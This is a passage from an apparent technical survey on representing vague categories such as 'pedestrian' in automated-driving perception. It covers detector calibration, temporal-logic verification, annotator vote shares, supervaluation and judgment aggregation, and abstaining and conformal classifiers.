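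Keeping the scores for all classes sometimes helps distinguish uncertainty about what an object is from a borderline case. A grey shape that may be a post might get 0.5 for "pedestrian" and 0.5 for "background", while a person astride a bicycle might get 0.5 for "pedestrian" and 0.5 for "cyclist". But a shape in fog that is certainly a person, either walking or riding, would get the same scores as the person astride the bicycle.

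Good calibration in fog doesn't help to separate poor visibility from borderline cases either. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on clear street scenes from Cityscapes and tested it on the same dataset with added fog. D-DETR's accuracy was considerably lower in fog, but its calibration error, measured against the overlap, rose only from 9.0 to 10.0 points. The lower scores matched the poorer detections fairly well, so a low score was appropriate in fog, just as it may be for a borderline case.

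### Scores as probabilities in temporal logic

Several systems use detector scores as probabilities of the basic statements in a temporal formula. Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2023), in *Specification-Driven Video Search via Foundation Models and Formal Verification*, a project from Ufuk Topcu's group at the University of Texas at Austin, search for videos that satisfy a rule:

1. A language model translates the rule into temporal logic. "Yield to pedestrians" becomes "always, if there is a pedestrian, the vehicle brakes".
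2. A detector gives each basic statement a score in each frame.
3. A curve fitted on the image collection ImageNet converts the score into the probability that the detection is right. Scores of 0.64 or more become 1, and scores of 0.38 or less become 0.
4. For each frame, the program creates one state for every combination of true and false statements. The probability of a state is the product of the probabilities of its statements.
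5. A probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all sequences of states that satisfy the formula. If the total is above 0.5, the video is a match.

The curve in step 3 is so steep that it is almost a cut-off at 0.56. A score of 0.52 becomes a probability of 0.12, and 0.60 becomes 0.88. Applying the curve to street scenes also assumes that the detector is right as often there as on ImageNet. The D-DETR result with a different dataset shows that such an assumption can fail.

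In a test on ten-image clips from the driving dataset nuScenes, about 95% of the search's matches satisfied the rules, and the search found more than 80% of the clips that did. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding* (Choi, Goel and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar construction to find scenes, and its results depend heavily on the detector. For queries of the form "A until B" on Waymo driving videos, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83 with the detector Mask R-CNN and 0.48 with the largest version of YOLOv8 tested.

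More recent systems use the method to answer questions about long videos. *NeuS-QA* (2025) computes the probability that a video satisfies a formula, and *RT-NeuS* (2026) does the same using one state for each window of consecutive frames. *NeuS-QA* defines each basic statement as either true or false, so its probabilities represent uncertainty about which it is. They can't represent that uncertainty for the person astride the bicycle, because there is no fact about whether the statement is true or false in that case.

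### Multiplying the scores of neighbouring frames

Step 4 of Yang and colleagues' method gives a new state the same probability whichever state came before it. The calculation therefore treats frames as independent. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a detector that is wrong in one will probably be wrong in the next.

Suppose someone gets a calibrated probability of 0.5 for "pedestrian" in each of ten neighbouring frames, and the person's real class stays the same throughout:

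| Statement | Independent frames | One class throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in every frame | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Pedestrian in at least one frame | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| The class changes at least once | 0.998 | 0 |

If a detector gives a person a 0.5 probability of being a pedestrian in each of ten nearly identical images, and the vehicle drives past without braking, multiplying the probabilities gives a 0.001 probability that the vehicle obeyed "always brake for pedestrians". The correct figure is 0.5, because the ten images contain little more information than one. Multiplication pushes the probability of "always" towards 0 and that of "at least once" towards 1.

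The result also depends on how often the program samples the video. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a video sampled at one frame per second had a 0.7% probability of satisfying "never show faces". If the program sampled twice as often and got the same scores, the probability would fall to its square, about 0.005%. That video fails either way, but a video with a probability of 60% would drop to 36% and no longer match.

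The same error occurs across space. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) examines the probability that a whole region of an image is free of objects. Models that are well calibrated for single pixels become less calibrated as the region grows. The product of the pixel probabilities for any region tends to zero as the pixels get finer, unless the model never errs.

The two cut-offs in step 3 probably partly explain Yang and colleagues' good search results. If most scores become 0 or 1, multiplying them gives the right answer whether or not the frames are independent. Dependence between frames is a problem only for scores in between, which the detector is likely to give to people in fog and people getting onto bicycles.

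A cautious team can report the range from Łukasiewicz's value to the minimum instead of a product, as it can for predicates whose link is unknown. For "pedestrian in every frame", this range is 0 to 0.5. A team that can track the person from frame to frame can do better by assigning the probability once, to the person. It then checks the recording twice, once with the person as a pedestrian throughout and once as a cyclist throughout, and weights each result by 0.5. If the fog thins, later frames add evidence and the weights should change. The size of the change depends on how strongly the detector's errors in neighbouring frames are correlated.

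Assigning a borderline person the same class throughout also holds the boundary fixed, as the supervaluational check did. In that case, if the score of 0.5 reflects an even split among annotators, a result of 0.5 means that the vehicle complied with the rule as half of them would apply it.

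## Annotators' votes as membership functions

A calibrated detector score estimates how annotators would label an object, so a team that wants membership degrees could ask the annotators directly. Suppose 50 people see a picture of someone with one leg over a bicycle frame, and 35 of them call this person a pedestrian. The person would then be a pedestrian to degree 0.7. This degree at least comes from people's judgments, unlike the membership function for "obstacle" that rises in a straight line from 5 to 15 cm.

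### Undecided people or different boundaries

In 1976 the psychologists Harry Hersh and Alfonso Caramazza asked people whether phrases such as "small" and "very large" applied to squares of different sizes, and took the share of "yes" answers as the degree of membership. *Typicality, Graded Membership and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) offers a model of why such shares rise gradually. In this model, a person compares the object with a typical member of the category and says "yes" if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Thresholds vary between people and occasions, so the share of "yes" answers rises along an S-shaped curve as similarity increases. This curve closely fitted earlier judgments of 482 items in 17 categories.

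Hampton nevertheless warns against equating the share of votes with the degree of membership. If 60% of people say that chess is a sport, each person may be undecided, with a 0.6 chance of saying "yes" on any occasion. Or 60% may firmly believe that it is a sport and 40% that it isn't. In the second case, each person has a sharp boundary rather than a graded category, and the boundaries differ between people.

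Asking the same people again helps separate the two accounts. If the 50 annotators have firm boundaries, the same 35 will say "pedestrian" next month. If each of them has a 0.7 chance of saying it, about 21 will change their answer, although the total will stay near 35. In 1978, Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg ran such a retest after a few weeks. Both accounts are partly right, because people did change their answers, mostly about borderline items, but less often than they disagreed with each other.

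In the rival supervaluational account, each annotator would supply one precisification of "pedestrian", and the vote share would be the weight of the precisifications that count the person as a pedestrian. The team would need no t-norm for compound statements, because it could count the annotators who accept both parts.

Real answers don't always follow this pattern. In one of Hampton's studies, nobody called a mushroom a fruit and 60% called it a vegetable, yet every participant put it under "fruits or vegetables". So at least 40% of them didn't answer as someone with two sharp boundaries would.

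### Training on votes

The best-known collection of votes on images is CIFAR-10H. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgments of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as "cat", "deer" and "truck". About 51 people classified each image. They had no time limit but were asked to be quick. Every 20 trials they saw an obvious image, and the researchers excluded 14 people who got too many of these wrong.

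Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs on the usual single labels and again on the vote shares. With vote shares, the target for an image might be 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog" instead of just "cat". Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a much less similar set of images. The networks also became far less confident in their wrong answers.

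Training on each image's own votes helped more than training on the average votes for its class. For one design, VGG, the cross-entropy between the network's output and people's votes was 0.54 after extra training on single labels. It fell to 0.42 when the target for every image was its class's average votes, and to 0.34 when the target was the image's own votes. Training on individual votes drawn at random from each image's distribution worked almost as well, at 0.35.

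CIFAR-10H is weaker evidence about borderline cases, because an animal whose blurred image splits the vote between "cat" and "dog" is usually definitely one or the other. The images are 32 pixels wide, and Peterson and colleagues chose them partly because low resolution makes people disagree.

Later studies find that training on votes changes a network's confidence more than its accuracy. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained classifiers on 1,103 CIFAR-10H images selected to cover all levels of disagreement. Accuracy was 78.5% with majority labels and 78.1% with vote shares, a difference chance could easily explain. Training on vote shares lowered the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the network's output matches the votes exactly, from 0.60 to 0.41. It also raised the correlation between the network's uncertainty and the annotators'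 disagreement from 0.35 to 0.49.

The fall in divergence is less impressive than it looks, because the training directly minimizes divergence. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) notes this problem in its own results on old manuscripts. Training on vote distributions brought the classifier closer to the experts' mix of labels but didn't make it more accurate. On transitional pages, which are the nearest thing to borderline cases in that study, one such method scored about 20 percentage points lower than ordinary training, though there were so few pages that the difference could be due to chance.

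Collecting many votes also corrects wrong labels, which could explain part of any improvement. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, had 480 people relabel handwritten and computer-generated digits. The majority label differed from the original for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the generated ones. Training on the full votes gave somewhat better accuracy than training on the new majority labels, but its main benefit was better calibration on images that people disagreed about.

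Majority labels damage calibration. Suppose each annotator has a 70% chance of calling an image of a certain kind "pedestrian". The majority label is then "pedestrian" for 78% of such images with 3 annotators, 92% with 11 and over 99% with 51. A network trained on these labels becomes more certain as the team adds annotators, even though they disagree as much as before. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) proves that calibration from majority labels gets harder as the number of annotators grows.

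Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, their votes are the correct target and not a noisy estimate of it. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) likewise calls for training on label distributions where the variation has plausible causes other than error. To apply either position, the team must know why a vote split.

### Why a vote splits

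The most common reason annotators disagree about driving images seems to be a poor view. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), which collected votes on pedestrians in KITTI, traces low agreement to distance, bad light and crowds in which people block one another from view.

In *Ambiguous Annotations*, Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024) add a second group of causes, which lie in the labelling guide. They describe a widely used rule that anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian. This settles the borderline case of someone astride a bicycle at a red light, but annotators can then disagree about whether the foot touches the ground, because the image may not show it clearly. Under the same rule, someone who scoots along on a bicycle changes class with every push. Schwirten and colleagues doubt that more rules would end such problems, because annotators forget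 the rules in a long guide.

Carelessness and true borderline status can split a vote too. One would expect the four causes to respond differently to three changes in the procedure:

| Cause | Ask the same person again | Show a better view | Clarify the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | slip usually disappears | little change | little change |
| Poor view | guess may change | agreement rises | little change |
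| Unclear instructions | answer mostly stays | little change | agreement rises |
| Borderline case | answer may waver | little change | agreement rises |

The last two causes are the hardest to tell apart, since a new rule fixes both. The team has to ask whether it already had an answer in mind that the guide didn't state. If so, the instructions were unclear, but if the team still has to decide on an answer, the case was borderline.

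Without repeat judgments, teams use rules of thumb. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) treats a four-to-one split between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" as one person's mistake, and other kinds of split as fair disagreement. This may often be right, but the fifth annotator could instead be drawing the boundary between the two labels in a different place. Asking that person again, with no time limit, would be an easy way to find out.

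A high share doesn't identify clear cases reliably either. When Penquitt and colleagues compared annotators' votes with expert ratings, the average vote share was only 0.74 for KITTI objects that the experts considered clear members of the proposed class. An object with a share of 0.7 may therefore be a clear case of a pedestrian that some distracted or badly placed voters misjudged.

A third button helps only if its meaning is clear. Penquitt and colleagues offered "can't solve" for objects that were ambiguous or unrecognizable, which puts the person astride a bicycle in the same group as a grey smudge. Schwirten and colleagues work with the answers "yes", "no" and "?" to the question whether an object is a human being, and combine them in a measure of ambiguity:

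ambiguity = 1 − (1 − share of "?") × 2 × |share of "yes" among definite answers − ½|

Thirty-five "yes" and 15 "no" votes give an ambiguity of 0.6. An even split, where every annotator could see well enough to answer, gives 1. Fifty question marks, where no annotator could, also give 1 by stipulation.

Separate "can't see" and "borderline" buttons would distinguish these cases, but a team should still ask annotators for their reasons. In a 2004 study, Hampton let people answer "intermediate" and then choose why. About a third of the answers reflected missing knowledge, a third ambiguous words, and a third doubt about whether to take the category in a broad or narrow sense.

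Pavlovic and colleagues asked for a separate "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each class. Applied to road users, this format would let an annotator call someone both a pedestrian and a cyclist, or neither. If annotators can choose only one class, the vote shares must add up to 1, so they can't show whether people think both words fit or neither does.

### Ignore regions and test results

Many driving datasets set difficult objects aside. KITTI marks "don't care" regions, typically with distant or crowded objects, and a tester normally disregards detections there. Missing a pedestrian in such a region costs the detector nothing. Penquitt and colleagues had annotators label these regions like the rest of the image, and average precision changed drastically:

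| Detector | Original KITTI labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5% | 27.3% |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7% | 26.7% |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2% | 39.4% |

The first two detectors were trained on the original labels, which left such objects out. Grounding DINO was not trained on KITTI, and some of its supposed false alarms were real objects. The test counted only objects whose class had at least 80% of the votes, so contested objects don't explain the changes.

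Schwirten and colleagues used a model's estimate of annotators' votes to remove contested objects from the pedestrian dataset EuroCity Persons. In one version, they removed every object with an ambiguity of 0.65 or more. If nobody chooses "?", these are the objects with a "yes" share between 32.5% and 67.5%. A detector trained without these objects raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more people, especially partly hidden ones. Removing the objects from the test set improved every measure, whether or not the detector had been trained on them.

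The treatment of contested cases can decide whether a detector meets a requirement such as "detect at least 95% of pedestrians". Suppose a test contains 80 clear pedestrians and 20 contested ones, and the detector finds 76 of the clear ones and 8 of the contested ones. It finds 84% of all 100 people and fails. If the team ignores the contested group, it finds exactly 95% and passes. With an ignore label, the requirement places no limit on what the vehicle does with a borderline pedestrian, so a test report should give both rates and the number of people ignored.

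### Turning votes into a verdict

A verification tool still needs a value of true or false for each statement. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026) study this step in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* using the theory of judgment aggregation, which deals with how a group can combine its members' opinions on logically connected questions. Their "perspectives" can be precisifications, sources of information or people, and here each perspective is an annotator.

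Suppose three annotators label an indistinct shape at the edge of the road:

| | Is a person | Is on the carriageway | Is a person on the carriageway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | true | true | true |
| Annotator 2 | true | false | false |
| Annotator 3 | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |
| Supervaluation | neither | neither | neither |

Each annotator's votes are consistent, but the majority accepts both parts and rejects the whole. If the requirement is to brake for every person on the carriageway, a tool that combines the majority labels for the two parts will require braking, while a tool that uses the votes on the whole statement will not.

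The two parts each have a share of 2/3 and the conjunction has 1/3, which is the value Łukasiewicz's "and" would give. If annotators 2 and 3 had both rejected both parts, all three shares would be 1/3, and the conjunction would have the value that the minimum rule gives. Only the individual ballots show which case occurred. Ciucci and Dubois, in *From paraconsistent three-valued logics to multiple-source epistemic logic*, discuss a third truth value for statements that some sources accept and others reject, and point out that it does not record which source took which side. If a dataset stores only "contested" for each part, the conjunction's value cannot be recovered from it.

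List and colleagues set out five conditions for a method of combining ballots:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the method returns a result for every possible set of logically consistent ballots.
- *Consequence-closed truth*: it accepts everything that follows from the statements it accepts.
- *Global unanimity preservation*: if all annotators agree on every statement, it adopts their common ballot.
- *Sentence-wise independence*: its result for a statement depends only on the votes on that statement.
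- *Sensitivity*: every annotator makes a difference for at least some set of ballots.

They prove that supervaluation is the only method that meets all five conditions. It accepts a statement exactly when every annotator does, so unanimous acceptance corresponds to supertruth.

The proof uses winning groups, which are groups whose agreement is enough for the method to accept a statement. Independence lets us describe the method by listing these groups, and consequence-closed truth makes the list the same for every statement. Suppose exactly the members of one winning group accept p, and exactly the members of another accept q. The method accepts p and q, so it must also accept "p and q", which only the people in both groups accept. The overlap of two winning groups is therefore a winning group too. Repeating this step gives a smallest winning group, and nobody outside it ever affects the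 result. By sensitivity, this group must contain everybody.

Majority voting fails because the overlap of two winning groups may not be a winning group. Any two of the three annotators form a winning group, but annotators 1 and 2 overlap with annotators 1 and 3 only in annotator 1, who is not a winning group alone.

If the method must also make every statement either true or false, and not both, no method meets all the conditions. If the sensitivity condition is dropped, the only method that meets the rest is to follow a single annotator on every statement. List and colleagues think this result has the same structure as epistemicism, since epistemicists hold that one of the candidate boundaries is the correct one.

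### Which condition to give up

A dataset builder who uses raw votes can hardly satisfy all five conditions. If 50 annotators each have a 2% chance of slipping, they will be unanimous about only 36% of perfectly clear pedestrians. Excluding annotators who fail attention checks relaxes sensitivity a little, which seems harmless, but it won't remove every slip.

Another option is to relax consequence-closed truth and accept any statement with a large enough majority. List and colleagues show that the accepted statements stay consistent if the quota is above (k − 1)/k, where k is the size of the largest set of statements that contradict each other only when all are taken together. For "person", "on the carriageway" and "not a person on the carriageway", k is 3 and the quota must exceed 2/3. "A pedestrian in all of 100 frames" raises k to 101 and the quota to more than 99%, which is almost unanimity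 again. The accepted statements can also be incomplete. With a quota of 75%, two statements with shares of 0.8 each pass, but their conjunction may have a share of only 0.6 and fail.

Giving up unrestricted domain works when annotators judge on a single scale. If they all judge debris by height alone and differ only in their cut-offs, the majority is always consistent, because it agrees with the annotator in the middle. With cut-offs of 6, 8, 9, 12 and 14 cm, the majority calls a block an obstacle from 9 cm upwards. Hampton reports that people judging pairs of colours between blue and purple violated such an order only 8 times in nearly 6,000 trials. But "pedestrian" has no single scale, and a requirement that adds "on the carriageway" brings in another scale.

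For most specifications, independence seems the easiest condition to give up. The team lists its basic statements, takes a majority vote on each, and uses the verification tool to compute everything else by classical logic. The labels then never contradict each other, and existing tools need no change.

A drawback is that the verdict depends on which statements are treated as basic. In the table above, the vehicle must brake if "person" and "on the carriageway" are separate basic statements, but not if "person on the carriageway" is a single one. Voting on the parts is more cautious in this case, but not always. If the rule is "the vehicle may drive over anything that is soft and small", voting on the parts can permit it to drive over an object that only one annotator in three considers both soft and small. The team should therefore settle the list of basic statements before it collects votes.

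To keep supervaluation, a team can evaluate the requirement separately on each annotator's labels and check whether the results agree. This preserves the links within each person's judgments, but each annotator must label the whole recording. Crowdsourced annotators rarely label a whole dataset. In CIFAR-10H, for example, each participant saw only 200 of the 10,000 images.

### Whether a vote share is checkable

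Two laboratories can measure a vote share independently, and they should get similar, though not identical, results even if individual annotators waver. With 35 of 50 votes, the 95% confidence interval for the share in the whole population runs from about 0.56 to 0.81. With 8 of 11 votes, it runs from 0.43 to 0.90, so it isn't certain that most people would say "pedestrian".

Laboratories are most likely to disagree when the share of the population that would say "pedestrian" is close to the quota. If a person counts as a pedestrian when at least 80% of annotators say so, and exactly 80% of the population would say so, two laboratories with 50 annotators each will reach opposite verdicts about half the time. Adding annotators narrows the range of shares for which this happens, but doesn't eliminate it.

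The share of votes also depends on how the question is asked. Penquitt and colleagues usually showed annotators a proposed class, but left it out for a sample to test its effect. For kitchen objects in COCO, the proposal raised the share of votes for the proposed class by 16.8 percentage points on average. In KITTI it made little difference. Annotators from a different population, such as a country where people ride bicycles every day, may also vote differently.

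"Counts as a pedestrian to degree 0.7" is therefore shorthand for a statement that also specifies the population of annotators, the instructions, the permitted answers and the number of votes. A pass-or-fail requirement also needs a quota, which the votes don't determine. If the team publishes the individual votes with the recording, every tester gets the same labels and verdict, so the requirement can be checked for that recording. A new recording needs new votes. A moving vehicle can't collect them, so a classifier has to take the annotators' place.

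## Abstaining classifiers and the third value

A classifier with a reject option can abstain, meaning that it gives no class label for some inputs. If a pedestrian classifier has this option, a monitor that reads its output receives one of three values: "pedestrian", "no pedestrian" or no answer. Whether the third can serve as a truth value depends on when the classifier abstains.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes an abstaining classifier as a pair of functions. One assigns a label to every input, and the other determines whether the output is that label or "don't know". Coverage is the share of inputs that get a label. Selective risk is the average loss on those inputs, which equals the error rate if every error counts as a loss of 1. A classifier that labels 800 of 1,000 road users and gets 16 of them wrong has a coverage of 80%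 and a selective risk of 2%. It could lower the risk by labelling only the easiest 100, so the two figures need to be read together.

In *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks*, Hasan, Abdar and colleagues (2023) found that most abstention methods train an ordinary network first and then set a threshold on a confidence score. Others build abstention into training, for example by adding an extra class.

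### Chow's rule

The standard rule for choosing the threshold comes from C. K. Chow. Suppose the loss is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and d for abstaining. If the most probable class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p. This is no greater than the loss from abstaining when p is at least 1 − d. With d = 0.1, the classifier answers when the top probability is 0.9 or more. With two classes, the top probability is never below 0.5, so a classifier with d above 0.5 never abstains.

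Errors on the road don't all cost the same. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the rule for any set of costs: find the label with the lowest expected cost, and abstain if even that exceeds the cost of abstaining. Let a missed pedestrian cost 100, needless braking 1, and slowing down to look again 0.5. If p is the probability of a pedestrian, asserting "pedestrian" has an expected cost of 1 − p and asserting "no pedestrian" one of 100p:

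| p | "Pedestrian" | "No pedestrian" | Abstain | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.2 | 0.5 | "no pedestrian" |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 | abstain |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 70 | 0.5 | "pedestrian" |

Suppose a classifier assigns probability p to a pedestrian being present, and the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a missed pedestrian and 0.5 for abstaining. Answering "pedestrian" has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is lower than the loss for abstaining when p is above 0.5. Answering "no pedestrian" has an expected loss of 100p, which is lower than the loss for abstaining when p is below 0.005. The classifier therefore abstains when p is between 0.005 and 0.5.

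Both boundaries are sharp, but they follow from the losses, not from the meaning of "pedestrian". If slowing down has a loss of only 0.2, because nobody is driving behind, the classifier abstains between 0.002 and 0.8. If that loss is more than about 0.99, the classifier never abstains, and a single boundary remains at about 0.0099.

The rule needs the true probabilities, which are usually unknown (Fischer, Hammer and Wersing, 2018, *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification*). Estimates must be especially accurate near the lower boundary. Even after recalibration, the detector D-DETR had an average calibration error of 0.9 percentage points, nearly twice the width of the range from 0 to 0.005.

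The costs are also hard to determine. Geifman and El-Yaniv give disengaging an autopilot as a case where they would be hard to set, and prefer to fix a limit on selective risk. But Franc and colleagues prove that fixing a cost of abstaining, a limit on risk or a minimum coverage leads to the same kind of strategy, with a threshold on expected cost. A team that demands a selective risk of at most 1% has therefore also set a cost of abstaining, and should work out what it is. If many inputs lie exactly on the threshold, the best strategy may have to accept some of them at random. A checkable requirement would need a fixed rule for those inputs instead.

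### Guarantees on the error rate

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the strictest limit, a selective risk of zero. Their strategy abstains on any input where the candidate classifiers that fit all the training labels disagree. If one of these classifiers is correct, the strategy never makes an error.

Answering only when all candidate classifiers agree has the same form as supertruth, with classifiers in place of precisifications. Suppose each candidate is a cut-off height for "obstacle". If the tallest block labelled "not an obstacle" is 7 cm and the shortest labelled "obstacle" is 9 cm, the classifier abstains between those heights, and further labels in that range narrow the gap. But the labels must all come from one cut-off. If one annotator calls an 8 cm block an obstacle and another says that a 10 cm block isn't one,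 no cut-off fits both labels and the strategy has no candidates left.

Geifman and El-Yaniv allow some error and work with any trained network. Their algorithm tries thresholds on labelled examples and computes an upper bound on the selective risk for each, which holds with a probability the user chooses. In an early test on the small images of CIFAR-10, they guaranteed an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence, and the network still labelled 79% of the test images. The guarantee assumes that the examples and later inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution.

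Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of abstaining. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, describe a common version:

1. Choose an error rate α, for example 0.1, and set aside n labelled examples, for example 99.
2. Record the score that the classifier gives to the correct label of each example.
3. Sort these scores and take the one in position α(n + 1) from the bottom, rounded down. Here it is the tenth lowest. Suppose it is 0.3.
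4. For a new object, return every label with a score of at least 0.3.

The set then contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α. This assumes only that the examples and the new object are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Researchers use "coverage" for both this probability and the share of inputs that get a label, so "inclusion rate" is a clearer name for the probability.

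A person with scores of 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "cyclist" gets the set {pedestrian}, and one with scores of 0.55 and 0.45 gets {pedestrian, cyclist}. The two-label set means that neither score was low enough to exclude its label at the chosen rate, not that both words apply or that the case is borderline. If the team lowers α to 0.01, more people get two labels, although the people themselves haven't changed. A set can be empty when there are many classes and all the scores are low.

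The 90% is also an average over all objects. If 95% of road users are cars and 5% are pedestrians, a method can reach 90% by including the correct label for 94.7% of the cars and none of the pedestrians. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) confirms on medical images that the guarantee doesn't hold for each class separately, and that it fails when class frequencies change.

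On road images, two-label sets seem to have little to do with borderline cases. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues computed class sets for a detector on KITTI, with a target coverage of 99%, in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026). The detector's first choice was already correct more than 99% of the time, but the sets contained 1.77 classes on average, and 3.46 with another scoring method. They did not compute class sets for two harder driving datasets, because greater uncertainty about the class would have made the sets even larger.

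### Rain, distance and other changes

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested how a rejection threshold performs when conditions change. They trained groups of four networks to detect cars in laser scans. The system discards a detection if the networks disagree too much about its position or if their average confidence is too low. Patel and Jung chose a threshold that kept the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones below a limit in one condition, then used it unchanged in another.

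One threshold was chosen in clear weather to keep wrong detections to at most 10% of those accepted. The share was 9% in clear weather but 17% in rain. The confidence measure separated right from wrong detections equally well in both conditions, but a larger share of detections in rain was wrong before the threshold was applied. Some thresholds still met a limit of 1% after conditions changed, but they discarded at least 71% of the correct detections.

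These results treat frames as independent, but neighbouring frames aren't. Patel and Jung count whole recordings instead, and show that a 1% limit requires at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and 368 more to test it, even if none contains an accepted error. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings. By this count, each change of conditions either had the outcome "not determined" or had no threshold to test, so the data could not show whether the 1% limit held.

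Abstaining more often doesn't necessarily make up for worse images. *Beyond Confidence* (Kumar, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) added simulated weather and blur to standard image collections. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, stronger motion blur raised the abstention rate from 27% to 58%, but the inclusion rate of the conformal sets still fell from 92% to 77%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) likewise found that selective classifiers become confidently wrong as inputs move away from the training data. A change in conditions can also raise the inclusion rate above its target. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) set prediction regions for vehicle paths to a 90% inclusion rate in slow traffic, and they contained 99.8% of the paths in fast traffic, which is easier to predict. A team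 can't tell which will happen without testing in each condition.

### Abstention as a truth value

Abstention depends on the classifier, whereas a borderline case is borderline whoever looks at it, so "abstain" should not be read as a middle value between true ("pedestrian") and false ("no pedestrian"). For example, a classifier might assign "pedestrian" a probability of 0.7 when a wrong label has a penalty of 1 and abstaining makes the vehicle slow down. It outputs "pedestrian" if the penalty for slowing down is 0.5, but abstains on the same image if that penalty is 0.2.

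Abstention also fails to match the predicate's borderline cases. Fischer and colleagues list two main reasons for rejecting an input: it lies close to a boundary or where classes overlap, or it is unlike anything in the training data. A person in fog and a person with one leg over a bicycle can both be rejected for the first reason. A pedestrian in an unusual costume can be rejected for the second, although "pedestrian" clearly applies. If 35 of 50 annotators call the person with one leg over a bicycle a pedestrian and the classifier reproduces their votes, it assigns a probability of 0.7 and doesn't abstain when the penalty for abstaining is 0.5.

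Abstentions also don't combine by Kleene's tables. A classifier may abstain on both "pedestrian" and "cyclist" for the half-mounted person, although the right answer to "pedestrian or cyclist" is a definite yes. Supervaluation gives that answer, as before, but Kleene's tables don't. Both fail when small probabilities add up. Suppose each of two shapes has a 0.004 probability of being a pedestrian. With the costs in the table, the classifier asserts "no pedestrian" for each. If the shapes are independent, the probability that at least one is a pedestrian is about 0.008, which is in the range for abstaining. So two definite answers of "no" combine into an abstention, while in both Kleene's logic and supervaluation "false or false" is false.

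El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy doesn't have this problem, because if all the candidates reject each part of an "or" statement, they all reject the whole statement too. But it requires the candidates to be unanimous, which thresholds on probabilities don't.

A monitor can still use abstentions if it treats each one as an open label, as it would a gap in a recording. The verdict is then as reliable as the labels the classifier did give, and the chance that all of those are correct falls as the recording gets longer.

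### Scoring a case with no correct label

All these guarantees concern how often the classifier is right. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) lists the existence of one correct label among the assumptions of standard conformal prediction. The half-mounted person has no such label, so a team has to decide what counts as right. Three of the options give different results for this person, again with 35 of 50 votes for "pedestrian" and the rest for "cyclist":

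| What the set must contain | {pedestrian} | {cyclist} | {pedestrian, cyclist} |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's label | right | wrong | right |
| A randomly chosen annotator's label | right with probability 0.7 | right with probability 0.3 | right |
| Every acceptable label | wrong | wrong | right |

Prediction sets are usually calibrated to include the majority's label, but the guarantee then covers only that label. Stutz and colleagues studied photographs of skin conditions on which dermatologists often disagreed. Their sets were meant to include the voted label 72% of the time, but fell short of that rate by 10% on average when measured against the dermatologists' own annotations.

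They therefore propose drawing labels at random from the annotators' votes during calibration. With one draw per example, the usual guarantee holds for the label of a randomly chosen annotator. Several draws per example make the result less dependent on chance, but draws for the same image aren't independent. *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (2026) explains that this lowers the proven inclusion rate to 1 − 2α, or 80% for a target of 90%, though in practice the rate often stays close to the target. According to *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026), setting aside more data restores the full guarantee.

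The third option appears in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), which allows an object to have several true labels and requires the prediction set to contain them all. This is closest to supervaluation, because a label is acceptable if some precisification assigns it. It also depends most on the labelling guide, which has to state the acceptable labels for each posture. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) covers a fourth option, in which the output is a range of vote distributions and is correct if it contains the annotators' actual distribution, which here would be 70% to 30%.

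The two-label set is right in every row, and it would also be right for someone who is clearly a pedestrian. A classifier that always returned both labels would therefore score perfectly, so each option needs a limit on how often the classifier may return more than one label.

### Limiting the third value

Software that assists a doctor can abstain and leave the case to the doctor, but a moving vehicle always has to act, because even keeping its speed is an action. Fischer and colleagues mention driver-assistance systems that switch off and hand control back to the driver, which can't work in a driverless vehicle. In Patel and Jung's system, the planner never receives rejected detections, so abstaining on a car has the same effect as reporting an empty road. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, a minimum share of real cars that must reach the planner.

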